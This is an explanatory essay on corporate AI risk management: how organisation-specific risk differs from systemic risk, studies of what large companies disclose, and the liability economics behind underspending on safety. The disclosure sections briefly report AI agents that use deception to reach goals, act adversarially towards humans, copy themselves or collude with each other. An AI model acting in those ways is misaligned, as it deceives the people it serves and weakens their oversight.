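# Why companies manage mainly their own AI risks, and what makes them consider systemic risk

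## What separates a firm's own AI risks from systemic risk?

AI risk management means identifying how an organisation's artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do harm, judging how likely and severe each harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Banks, hospitals and retailers do this for the tools they buy, and the companies that train AI models do it for the models they sell. Some harms affect the firm itself, through a fine, a lawsuit, an outage or a loss of customers. Others fall mostly on people who never dealt with the firm, such as depositors at other banks or households on the same electricity grid, and in the extreme case on everyone.

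In the blog post *Existential and Systemic AI Risks* (August 2024), Lumenova AI predicts that most private organisations will focus narrowly on the AI risks specific to themselves. It expects most businesses to lack the time, resources, knowledge or interest to work out how their use of AI might contribute to wider harm "unless they're required to do so under existing regulations or industry standards". The forecast is plausible, but it is a hypothesis, as the post offers no survey, count or case to support it. Lumenova also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI governance software and ends the post with an invitation to book a product demonstration.

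The claim also combines a description of what firms do, an explanation of why they do it, and a prediction that rules or standards would change it. Any one of these could be wrong even if the other two are right. A firm with ample time and expertise might still ignore a harm because it would never have to pay for the damage, in which case more knowledge would change little. A legal duty might lead firms to produce documents without changing their decisions. "Most businesses" also allows for exceptions, and the obvious candidates are the companies that train the most powerful models.

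### Four kinds of risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines it more broadly as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives" (quoted in Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). When a company applies the standard, the objectives are normally its own, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it interferes with those objectives.

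In one of Kasirzadeh's illustrations, a language model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, which makes the expected cost $5,000 per consultation. This figure includes only what the provider would pay in claims, so an injury for which nobody sues would add nothing to it.

An organisation-specific risk is a possible loss that falls on the firm itself, such as a fine, a lawsuit, an outage or damage to its reputation. A systemic risk is a risk to a whole system, such as a financial market, infrastructure or a society, and no single firm bears it in full. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large economic damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

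Scholars and lawmakers define the most severe risks differently. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, counts a decline as existential if humanity's potential could not recover from it, even if people survive. A 2022 US statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 6*, limits "existential" to extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would set back civilisation worldwide. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a far lower threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts a single incident of certain kinds as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage.

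The four terms overlap because "organisation-specific" and "systemic" describe who bears a loss, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe its size. A bank that collapses in a financial crisis suffers a loss of its own and passes losses on to others, so its collapse is both organisation-specific and systemic. If hundreds of lenders used one biased model to turn down the same applicants, the harm would be systemic but not catastrophic in the sense of mass death. Every existential risk is catastrophic, but very few catastrophes threaten humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh adds that smaller harms may pile up and weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

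### Three uses of the word "systemic"

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, and the financial definitions below all depend on how firms are connected. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the term from literature on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off others across the system, to the EU rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Those rules define systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy, and the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses nearly the same wording. The economists Kaufman and Scott emphasize breakdown of the entire system "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". For the legal scholar Schwarcz, the defining feature is a chain in which one event causes successive losses from institution to institution.

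The AI Act's definition of systemic risk emphasizes capabilities more than connections. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Hacker and colleagues object to the first condition because, on the reading they think prevails, it excludes any danger that is about as high in older models as in the newest ones, however high it is. They prefer the EU's earlier Digital Services Act, which doesn't define systemic risk but lists the harms that very large online platforms must assess, from illegal content to damage to elections.

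Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopt the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which they note differs from the financial one, and interpret it broadly as large-scale threats to societies or economies. From 86 academic documents, they drew 13 categories, including discrimination, environmental harm, concentration of power, warfare and loss of control over AI. The last two overlap with catastrophic and existential risk. The taxonomy records the risks discussed in the literature and does not assess how plausible they are.

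Writers on social change use "systemic" in yet another way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines systemic risks in its glossary as those that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is nearly the opposite of the AI Act's definition, as the report notes. Its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy, while help with biological weapons comes under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among its four specified systemic risks, but not jobs.

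So two companies can both report that they manage systemic risk while doing almost entirely different things. Lumenova's own definition of systemic risk also includes the breakdown of a single large organisation. Under that definition, a big firm that protects only itself would already be managing a systemic risk, so nobody could test the forecast. To make it testable, "systemic" has to refer to a system larger than the firm.

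### Developers, deployers and general-purpose models

An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system combines one or more models with the other parts a user needs, such as a chat window and content filters. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and be built into many products, whereas a narrow one does little beyond one task, such as ranking search results or playing chess.

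A developer is a firm that trains a model or builds an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system in its work or offers it to customers. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the few companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act uses "provider" where most writers use "developer", and the term also covers a firm that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name.

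These roles determine which risks each firm can see. A developer can test its model but cannot follow every way customers use it. A deployer knows its own use well but knows little about how the model came to behave as it does. Bengio and colleagues report that little information passes between firms along this chain, which makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely or most damaging.

### The ordinary risk-management cycle

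Most risk-management standards describe the same cycle under different names. Bengio and colleagues divide it into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds a planning stage at the start. In daily practice, companies identify, assess, treat and monitor risks.

To identify risks, staff list what could go wrong by consulting experts and users and by threat modelling, which maps how an attacker or a fault could lead to harm. They then assess each risk by estimating its likelihood and severity, often on a grid called a risk matrix, using tests and "red teams" that attack the system. To treat a risk, they can reduce it with filters or access limits, pass part of it to a supplier or insurer by contract, drop the project, or accept the risk. They also monitor the system in use and log incidents, and use these records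 in the next round of identification.

The risk management loop relies on a risk register and a risk appetite. The register records every risk with its priority, its treatment plan and a named owner who is accountable for it. The risk appetite, or tolerance, is the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take on; in a bank, the board sets it. A risk needs more treatment only if it exceeds this limit.

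A firm can use this procedure to enter harms to society in its risk register, but deciding how much of that risk to accept is harder. When a board sets a limit for harm to outsiders, it is deciding how much danger other people will face, rather than how much of the firm's own money to risk. Bengio and colleagues note that thresholds are especially hard to set for risks with wide effects on society, and that no established mechanism exists to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Existing standards also offer limited help with the newest systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that most AI-specific standards predate frontier AI and were written with narrow systems in mind.

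### A bank with a bought-in chatbot

Suppose a mid-sized bank licenses a general-purpose model from a frontier developer, connects it to product documents and customer records, and offers it in the bank's app as a chatbot under the bank's own name. The bank is the deployer and also built the system around the model, but it did not train the model and cannot inspect the training.

How much the bank's supervisor requires depends on the country. In October 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI and take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that the draft would have boards identify where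 the bank uses AI, judge how much each use matters, keep an inventory and stay within the risk appetite. For bought-in models, a handbook from an MAS-linked consortium adds vendor assessment and contract terms, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. In the United States, the bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026 with the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI, the kind that writes the chatbot's answers, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

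The bank's first list of risks would probably resemble the one that Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) takes from the MAS draft: customer data leaking to an outside AI tool, attackers manipulating the model into giving false answers, and copyright claims. All of these can cost the bank money, including through lawsuits. American Banker cites a count by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT in which US suits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The base year predates ChatGPT, so the percentage is better evidence that suits are increasing than of how many there are.

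An example with invented figures shows how one item moves through the cycle. The chatbot handles two million conversations a year, and in one of every 10,000 it gives an answer that costs the customer $500, perhaps by misstating a charge for early repayment. Customers lose $100,000 a year in total. A quarter of those affected notice and complain, and the bank refunds them in full, which costs it $25,000. The risk's owner, say the head of digital banking, compares this $25,000 with the bank's risk appetite of $50,000 a year for such errors and accepts the risk. Customers bear the other $75,000. If the owner had counted the full $100,000, the chatbot would have exceeded the limit.

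| Harm | What reaches the bank's accounts | What stays with others |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks to an outside AI tool | Fines, claims, lost customers | Lost privacy and later fraud that nobody traces back |
| Wrong answers about charges or loans | Refunds to those who complain | Losses of customers who never notice |
| An attacker manipulates the chatbot | Fraud losses, repairs | Losses the bank does not refund |
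| Copyright infringement | Damages, legal fees | Uses that the rights holder never discovers |
| The model goes down for a day | Call-centre costs, lost sales | Disruption across every firm on the same model |
| Many banks' chatbots give the same false answer | This bank's share of the damage | Losses at other banks and in the wider economy |
| Someone else misuses the same model for a major attack | Usually nothing directly | Deaths, damage to infrastructure |

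The outage and the shared false answer look harmless in a single bank's risk register. A bank can sensibly plan to send customers to its call centre if the chatbot is down for a day. But if twenty banks license the same model, all twenty may have that plan, and perhaps none will have listed the risk of twenty call centres being overloaded in the same hour. A false answer about whether deposits are safe would be worse, since customers of several banks might move their money at once. Hacker and colleagues call this dependence on one widely adopted model a single-model systemic risk. They also warn that separate models with similar training data or design can fail together, so a bank that changes supplier may still be exposed. Yet such a fault would fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk if older models shared it to about the same degree, even though a financial regulator would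 recognise it as systemic.

The bank does not cause a stranger's misuse of the model and cannot prevent it, so it would be odd to expect the bank's risk register to include it. The frontier developer that sold the model is the firm that can test it for dangerous capabilities and withhold it.

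## Which AI risks do large companies acknowledge?

The bank in that example is invented. A real bank would keep its risk register private, so researchers have to learn which AI risks companies consider from what companies publish or what their managers say in surveys. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that condenses 74 earlier frameworks.

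A company acknowledges an AI risk when it says publicly that the risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it describes a response. One sentence in an annual report can be enough. If a company acknowledges no risks by this definition, the researchers found nothing it had published on how AI might do harm.

### How the researchers counted

The sample includes the world's 100 most valuable listed companies on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. Each company in the random group represents nine companies, so it is counted nine times in estimates for the 1,000 largest.

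In January and February 2026, the researchers searched company websites, used AI agents to look for documents elsewhere, and added each company's latest annual report. They collected 539 documents, including sustainability reports, codes of ethics and statements of AI principles. In June, they emailed the companies to invite corrections. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

A search for 165 terms found about 7,000 passages, which OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 sorted by risk. A human reviewer then examined the evidence and made the final decision on each risk for each company. The team tested the model against human coders on 500 passages, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk at all, the model generally agreed with the humans more than they agreed with one another, with scores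 of 0.64 to 0.88 compared with 0.43 to 0.72. Because trained coders disagree this often about what counts as an acknowledgement, a gap of two or three points between risks means little.

### What companies named

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Lack of involvement with AI cannot explain this, because 96 of the 100 use AI in their own work or offer it to customers. On average, the 100 companies acknowledged 2.9 of the 24 risks. For the 1,000 largest companies, Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% acknowledged no AI risk (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%) and that the average was 1.1 risks.

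The table shows ten of the risks. "General-purpose developers" are the 13 companies among the 100 largest that build general-purpose AI models. The last column gives the experts' estimated chance that each risk will cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. "Severe" harm starts at roughly 100 casualties or $100 million in losses.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) | General-purpose developers | Experts' likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm |
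|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 85% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 62% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 46% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 69% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | 69% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 46% | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 31% | 54% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | 15% | 39% |
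| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 53% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0.0% | 0% | 50% |

Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people who design or use it. Dangerous capabilities are things an AI system can do that could enable mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. Competitive dynamics means that developers or states race to build and release AI and neglect safety to do so. Power centralization is the concentration of power and wealth among those who control advanced AI.

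The first five risks in the table account for over half of all acknowledgements. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralization. The 0.9% for competitive dynamics in the wider group comes from a single company, Wolters Kluwer, which was counted nine times. In an e-book, the Dutch publisher of professional information warned about other firms' conduct, saying that some AI vendors might cut corners to stay competitive.

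The number of AI risks that companies acknowledge varies widely by sector. Among the 100 largest companies, those in the information sector (software, telecoms and media) acknowledged 7.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 for banks and insurers and 0.6 for a mixed group of miners, oil companies, carmakers and food producers.

### Whose losses the statements describe

The two leading risks seem at first to conflict with the idea that companies attend mainly to their own losses. Discrimination harms applicants rejected by a biased system, and the category "weapons and cyberattacks" includes biological weapons. If a third of the largest companies worry publicly about mass harm, the forecast that most firms will stay narrowly focused seems too pessimistic.

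The 35% includes both companies that fear AI-assisted cyberattacks and companies whose own products might help attackers, because Saeri and colleagues counted them under the same heading. In its 2025 annual report, PepsiCo warned that AI might help attackers improve malware and so raise the company's cybersecurity risks. T-Mobile US warned that attackers with AI tools would be harder to detect and investigate. Google and Microsoft discussed the chance that their own models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

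"Devaluation of human creativity" has the same ambiguity. The researchers define it as damage to economic and cultural systems that depend on human effort. Some companies described such damage, including the Japanese trading house Itochu, which wrote about the financial harm to performers when AI-generated content mimics their voices. But Apple warned about infringement risks from training on copyrighted material, and Qualcomm warned that it could lose intellectual property rights by using AI in product development. Similarly, the mining company Vale appears under disinformation because it feared that fabricated material could turn public opinion against the company.

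The researchers published these examples to illustrate their categories, so the examples cannot show what share of statements concern the company's own losses. They do show that counting statements by type of risk can overstate how much attention companies give to harm beyond the firm, because an organisation-specific risk and a systemic one can have the same label.

Discrimination is harder to explain as a matter of self-interest. SAP, the German software company, wrote that hiring software trained on past decisions could reproduce the biases in them. Job applicants would be harmed most, but in many countries they can sue or complain to a regulator, so the company is at risk too. A company could write the same sentence in its report out of legal or ethical concern, and the count can't show which motivated it.

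A few companies acknowledged AI risks well beyond those to their own business. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, told the Australian government that self-regulation alone would not stop firms from deploying AI carelessly for profit. JPMorgan Chase and IBM mentioned that AI could displace workers. Such statements are rare, and only 3 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged inequality or unemployment.

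### Do companies name the risks that experts fear most?

The team used its own companion survey as a benchmark. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered the same 24 risks and surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing the others' ratings and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective steps.

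The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards are adopted. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. With practical safeguards, five risks still had at least a 10% chance.

There is good reason to doubt the levels. Many participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The participants are also specialists with no track record as forecasters. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but under a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

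Only the order of the risks matters for a comparison with companies, and an error that inflates every estimate equally would not change it. However, only people with expertise in a risk rated it, between 34 and 163 per risk, so the ranking compares different groups' views of their own subjects. One survey question avoided this problem by asking all participants to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralization with 24%. Loss of consensus reality, the breakdown of a shared picture of the facts, was also in the top five with 22%. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged power centralization or loss of consensus reality, so at least part of the mismatch does not depend on who rated which risk.

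In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues ranked 23 risks by expected harm and by how many of the 100 largest companies acknowledged them. They left out the welfare of AI systems because the experts had understood that question in different ways. Spearman's rho, which measures how well two rankings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The interval is wide because there were only 23 risks. It rules out a strong tendency for companies to name the gravest risks most often, but is compatible with anything from a weak tendency to do so to a fairly marked tendency to name them least often. When practical safeguards were assumed, rho was −0.26, and the interval again included zero.

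Experts estimated that discrimination and misalignment each had about a 39% chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm, but 41 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 2 acknowledged misalignment.

### Exposure and responsibility

The experts also rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5. They were asked to consider how much the sector depends on AI and how badly the harm would affect it. Saeri and colleagues did find a link between these ratings and what companies publish. A company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each additional point of vulnerability (interval 4.0 to 10.8). Since the ratings concern harm to the company's own sector, this result fits the view that firms look first at what could hurt them.

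Companies acknowledge a risk more often when experts rate their sector as more vulnerable to it, but this is weaker evidence that exposure drives acknowledgment than it seems. Experts rated the information sector extremely vulnerable to 22 of the 23 risks, and technology companies talk about AI more than any others do. That alone could produce much of the pattern, as a comparison of two other sectors suggests. Among the 100 largest companies, financial firms acknowledged 2.9 risks on average and electronics makers 3.0, even though experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the risks and manufacturing, which includes electronics, only moderately vulnerable to nearly all of them. Exposure is also far from enough to make companies acknowledge a risk. Where experts judged a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, its companies failed to acknowledge that risk 77% of the time.

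Saeri and colleagues report that experts in the Delphi survey saw AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility here combined a duty to lead, the skills and resources to act, and a causal role in the harm.

Companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts held their type of firm responsible for it. For general-purpose developers, this result is weak evidence because their responsibility scores varied so little, from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Infrastructure providers, which supply chips, computing power or data, offer a better test because their scores ranged from 2.4 to 4.8. Of these providers, 40% acknowledged environmental harm, the risk for which experts held them most responsible, while 48% acknowledged discrimination, which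 had one of the lowest scores. Their choice of risks to mention seems to depend more on which topics are already familiar in corporate reporting than on which risks experts would assign to them.

### The general-purpose developers

The 13 general-purpose developers acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks each, more than other companies did. Four of them acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which no other company among the 100 largest did. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment.

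The two were Google and IBM. Google noted in its 2024 safety framework that protecting against systems that act adversarially towards humans might require additional components. IBM gave a fuller account in a guide to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It described agents that apply learned goals wrongly in new situations or use deception to reach a goal.

Thirteen companies is a small sample for calculating percentages, and most of them are not the firms people have in mind when they discuss catastrophic risk. Saeri and colleagues counted any company that creates a general-purpose model, so the group includes Samsung, Salesforce, the chipmaker AMD and the telecoms operator China Mobile. Building models was the main AI role of only three: Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are missing. The researchers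 sampled by stock-market value, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares. The figure of 15% therefore describes large listed companies that also make general-purpose models, rather than frontier developers.

The choice of documents may also have lowered the figures for this group. The researchers left out model cards, in which developers describe a single model and often its safety tests, because they wanted to study companies rather than individual products. A developer that discusses misalignment only in its model cards would be counted as not mentioning it.

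### What companies tell US investors

In an earlier study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) looked at many more companies in much less depth. They searched over 30,000 annual filings by more than 7,000 companies for AI-related terms. These filings, called 10-Ks, go to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and each has a section on the most significant risks to the company or its securities. The share of companies that mentioned AI in this section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

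Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some may have thought hard about a technology they barely use. Others may have added a general sentence about AI because it is easy to write and offers some protection against shareholders, who have sued companies for failing to warn them about AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found stock phrases in every group of companies they examined, but did not measure how common they were.

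To see what the warnings were about, they read 444 sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk and did not describe it as part of their business. They sorted the sentences into four categories:

| Category | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Legal | New rules, compliance costs, lawsuits, intellectual property |
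| Competitive | Falling behind rivals, the cost of investing in AI |
| Reputational | Damage to the company's name |
| Societal | Cyberattacks, fraud, privacy breaches, bias, unreliable systems |

Legal risks took up the most space, followed by competitive, societal and reputational risks. Legal, competitive and reputational risks are organisation-specific by definition, and societal risks overlap with them. For example, the energy technology company Baker Hughes, like PepsiCo, warned of attackers who use AI. Cognizant, an IT services firm, presented a hazard to others as a cost to shareholders when it wrote that testing AI for safety, accuracy and bias could be costly and "potentially impact our profit margins".

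The large technology companies tended to attribute societal harm to others. Meta cautioned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI technologies. This is a fair caution, but the researchers found that these companies rarely acknowledged their own part in creating the technology that others might misuse.

In the competitive category, companies often write about an AI race, and the danger they describe is losing it. Experts fear that the race itself will lead developers to release unsafe systems. The newer study, which calls this risk "competitive dynamics", found it in none of the documents of the 100 largest companies.

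None of the 50 filings mentioned dangerous capabilities, the displacement of workers or environmental harm from AI. US law requires companies to disclose only what is material, meaning important enough to matter to investors, so filings are a poor place to look for such risks. Saeri and colleagues also searched sustainability reports and AI principles, and found that 16% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged environmental harm. Its absence from investor filings therefore seems to be partly a result of the filing rules. In the wider search, only 4% of companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and still none acknowledged power centralization.

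### Silence and action

A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or inviting criticism. It may also publish principles without changing what it does. *Unmitigated?* set out to match each risk with the measures companies took against it, but the companies' descriptions were too vague. It could establish only that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure. Only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported measures without naming one.

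Surveys of managers suggest more activity than public documents do. The consulting firm McKinsey and Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on AI trends, have surveyed companies on responsible AI two years in a row. The latest round began in December 2025 and had nearly 500 respondents, according to MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the share of surveyed businesses without a responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, and that jobs devoted to AI governance grew by 17%.

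A company that does not publicly acknowledge AI risks may still have internal rules for AI. While 62% of companies did not acknowledge AI risks publicly, only 11% had no AI policy. The two figures describe different groups of companies, and managers who answer a survey on responsible AI probably work at firms interested in it, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully.

The existence of a policy does not show which harms it covers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an average maturity score of 2.3 out of 4. At level 2, a company is still integrating basic practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. More respondents than a year earlier considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, and companies encounter this sort of fault in daily use. According to MUFG, technology, information security and compliance departments are mainly responsible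 for AI governance. These departments have good reason to look for faulty outputs, intrusions and breaches of rules, but few have a mandate to ask what happens if many companies rely on the same model.

In both years of the survey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This rise may be partly due to chance, because 8% of nearly 500 organisations is only about 40. Among all organisations surveyed, the share that rated their response to incidents as excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

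Companies are handing more work to AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 27% a year before. When many agents interact, they can collude, expose new security holes or pass errors from one to the next until a whole process fails. Of the 100 largest companies, only IBM, which sells agents, acknowledged such multi-agent risks in the documents that Saeri's team collected, which are mostly from 2025 and before.

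## Why does a profit-seeking firm underspend on preventing large harms to others?

A company can know that its AI system might hurt people, say so in its annual report, and still have little reason to pay for prevention. Economists explain this with the idea of an externality, a cost that a firm's decision imposes on others and that the firm does not pay. The $75,000 a year in losses that the bank with the bought-in chatbot left with its customers was an externality. Suppose a supplier offered to remove the errors for $40,000 a year. The bank and its customers together would gain from the fix, but the bank would decline because it would save only the $25,000 a year it pays in refunds.

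A firm that harms others normally loses money as a result, because customers avoid products they think unsafe, victims sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that these pressures also act on AI companies but seem weaker than in other industries. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and even well-informed customers pay mainly for their own protection. One of their examples is a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Drivers have good reason to pay for working brakes, but the pedestrians they might hit have no part in the sale. The problem is worse with software that scores defendants before trial, because courts buy the software and defendants suffer from its mistakes.

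According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. A gradual loss of trust in what people read online meets all three conditions, because many companies' models would contribute to it over years and no court could work out each company's share. Future generations may also bear some of the harm, and they can't sue the companies or switch to a competitor.

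Most economic models of this problem assume that firms care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption, though they do not find it plausible. They argue that other motives, such as employees' concern for the public, will rarely make a company less careful, so a model of pure profit describes something close to the worst case.

### Harm larger than the company

Even if victims could trace every harm and courts always awarded full damages, a company could not pay more than it has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. By the same logic, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear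 plant that could cause billions in losses.

In the model, a firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm L. Society as a whole pays for the care and suffers the expected harm, so it wants the x that minimises

x + p(x)L.

The minimum lies where the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. A firm with assets y of at least L therefore faces the same sum as society and chooses the same x. A firm with assets below L can lose only y. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, it minimises

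x + p(x)y

and stops spending sooner, at the point where the last dollar saves it one dollar of its own expected payments.

An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, shows how large the gap can be. If a firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x) = 0.01·exp(−x/10), which is 1% with no spending and is divided by about 2.7 for every additional $10 million. The loss L is 100,000, or $100 billion, which Saeri's expert survey used as one of its thresholds for a catastrophe. The best spending for society is then 10·ln(L/1,000), or about $46 million. Replacing L with y gives what a poorer firm spends.

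| Company's assets ($ million) | Spending on care ($ million) | Accident probability left | Expected harm to everyone ($ million) | Damages the company expects to pay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 46 | 0.0001 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 0.001 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

The company with $10 billion spends $23 million less on care, which adds $90 million to the expected harm. The company with $1 billion spends nothing, because even its first dollar of care would reduce the damages it expects to pay by no more than a dollar. All three companies expect to pay $10 million in damages, so the risk would look equally large in their risk registers, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold.

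Limited assets also distort a company's decision about whether to run the activity at all. The company with $1 billion would launch any product that earned it more than $10 million, even though the launch imposes an expected loss of $1 billion, nearly all of it on other people.

Companies spend even less on prevention when harm is hard to trace to them. If victims could prove their case after only one accident in ten, a company able to pay the full $100 billion would have the same expected liability as the $10 billion company in the table, and would spend $23 million. Under the same odds, the company with $10 billion would spend nothing.

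### Why a negligence rule helps some firms

Under a negligence rule, the firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a court sets the required spending at the best level, $46 million. A firm that spends this much owes nothing after an accident, whereas under strict liability the same spending only makes a payment less likely. The last few dollars needed to reach the required level therefore save the firm much more under negligence than under strict liability.

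Under strict liability, a company with $50 billion would spend $39 million on prevention and expect to pay another $10 million in damages, $49 million in all. Under negligence, it can avoid liability by spending $46 million on prevention, so it chooses this cheaper option. A company with $10 billion ignores the standard, because spending only what it would under strict liability brings its expected total, including damages, to $33 million. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give an equation for the level of assets at which a firm switches. In this example it is about $37 billion, so the negligence rule corrects the behaviour of firms with between $37 billion and $100 billion but doesn't change that of poorer ones.

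The rule is also harder for a court to apply, because the court has to know what the right amount of care is. Engineers can testify about that for a car's brakes, but Askell and colleagues doubt that even the developer of a new AI model can measure its expected harm well. And a firm that meets the standard pays for none of the harm that remains, so it has a reason to do too much of a dangerous activity.

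Shavell simplified by treating care as effort, which leaves the firm's assets untouched. When a firm pays for care with money, it has less left for victims to claim, which can act as a subsidy for care. Miceli and Segerson, building on work by the economist Beard, show that such a firm may spend too much as well as too little. In the example, the correction changes each company's spending by at most about $100,000, because it spends very little on care relative to its assets. More seriously, a firm may be able to shield assets from claims through its corporate structure. A wealthy group could then behave like a poor company by having a thinly funded subsidiary do the risky work.

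How much of this applies to AI depends on the size of the harm. A very large technology company could pay $100 billion in damages. But if a catastrophe killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. No company could pay that, so every developer is judgment-proof for harm on that scale.

### A test in the Texas oil fields

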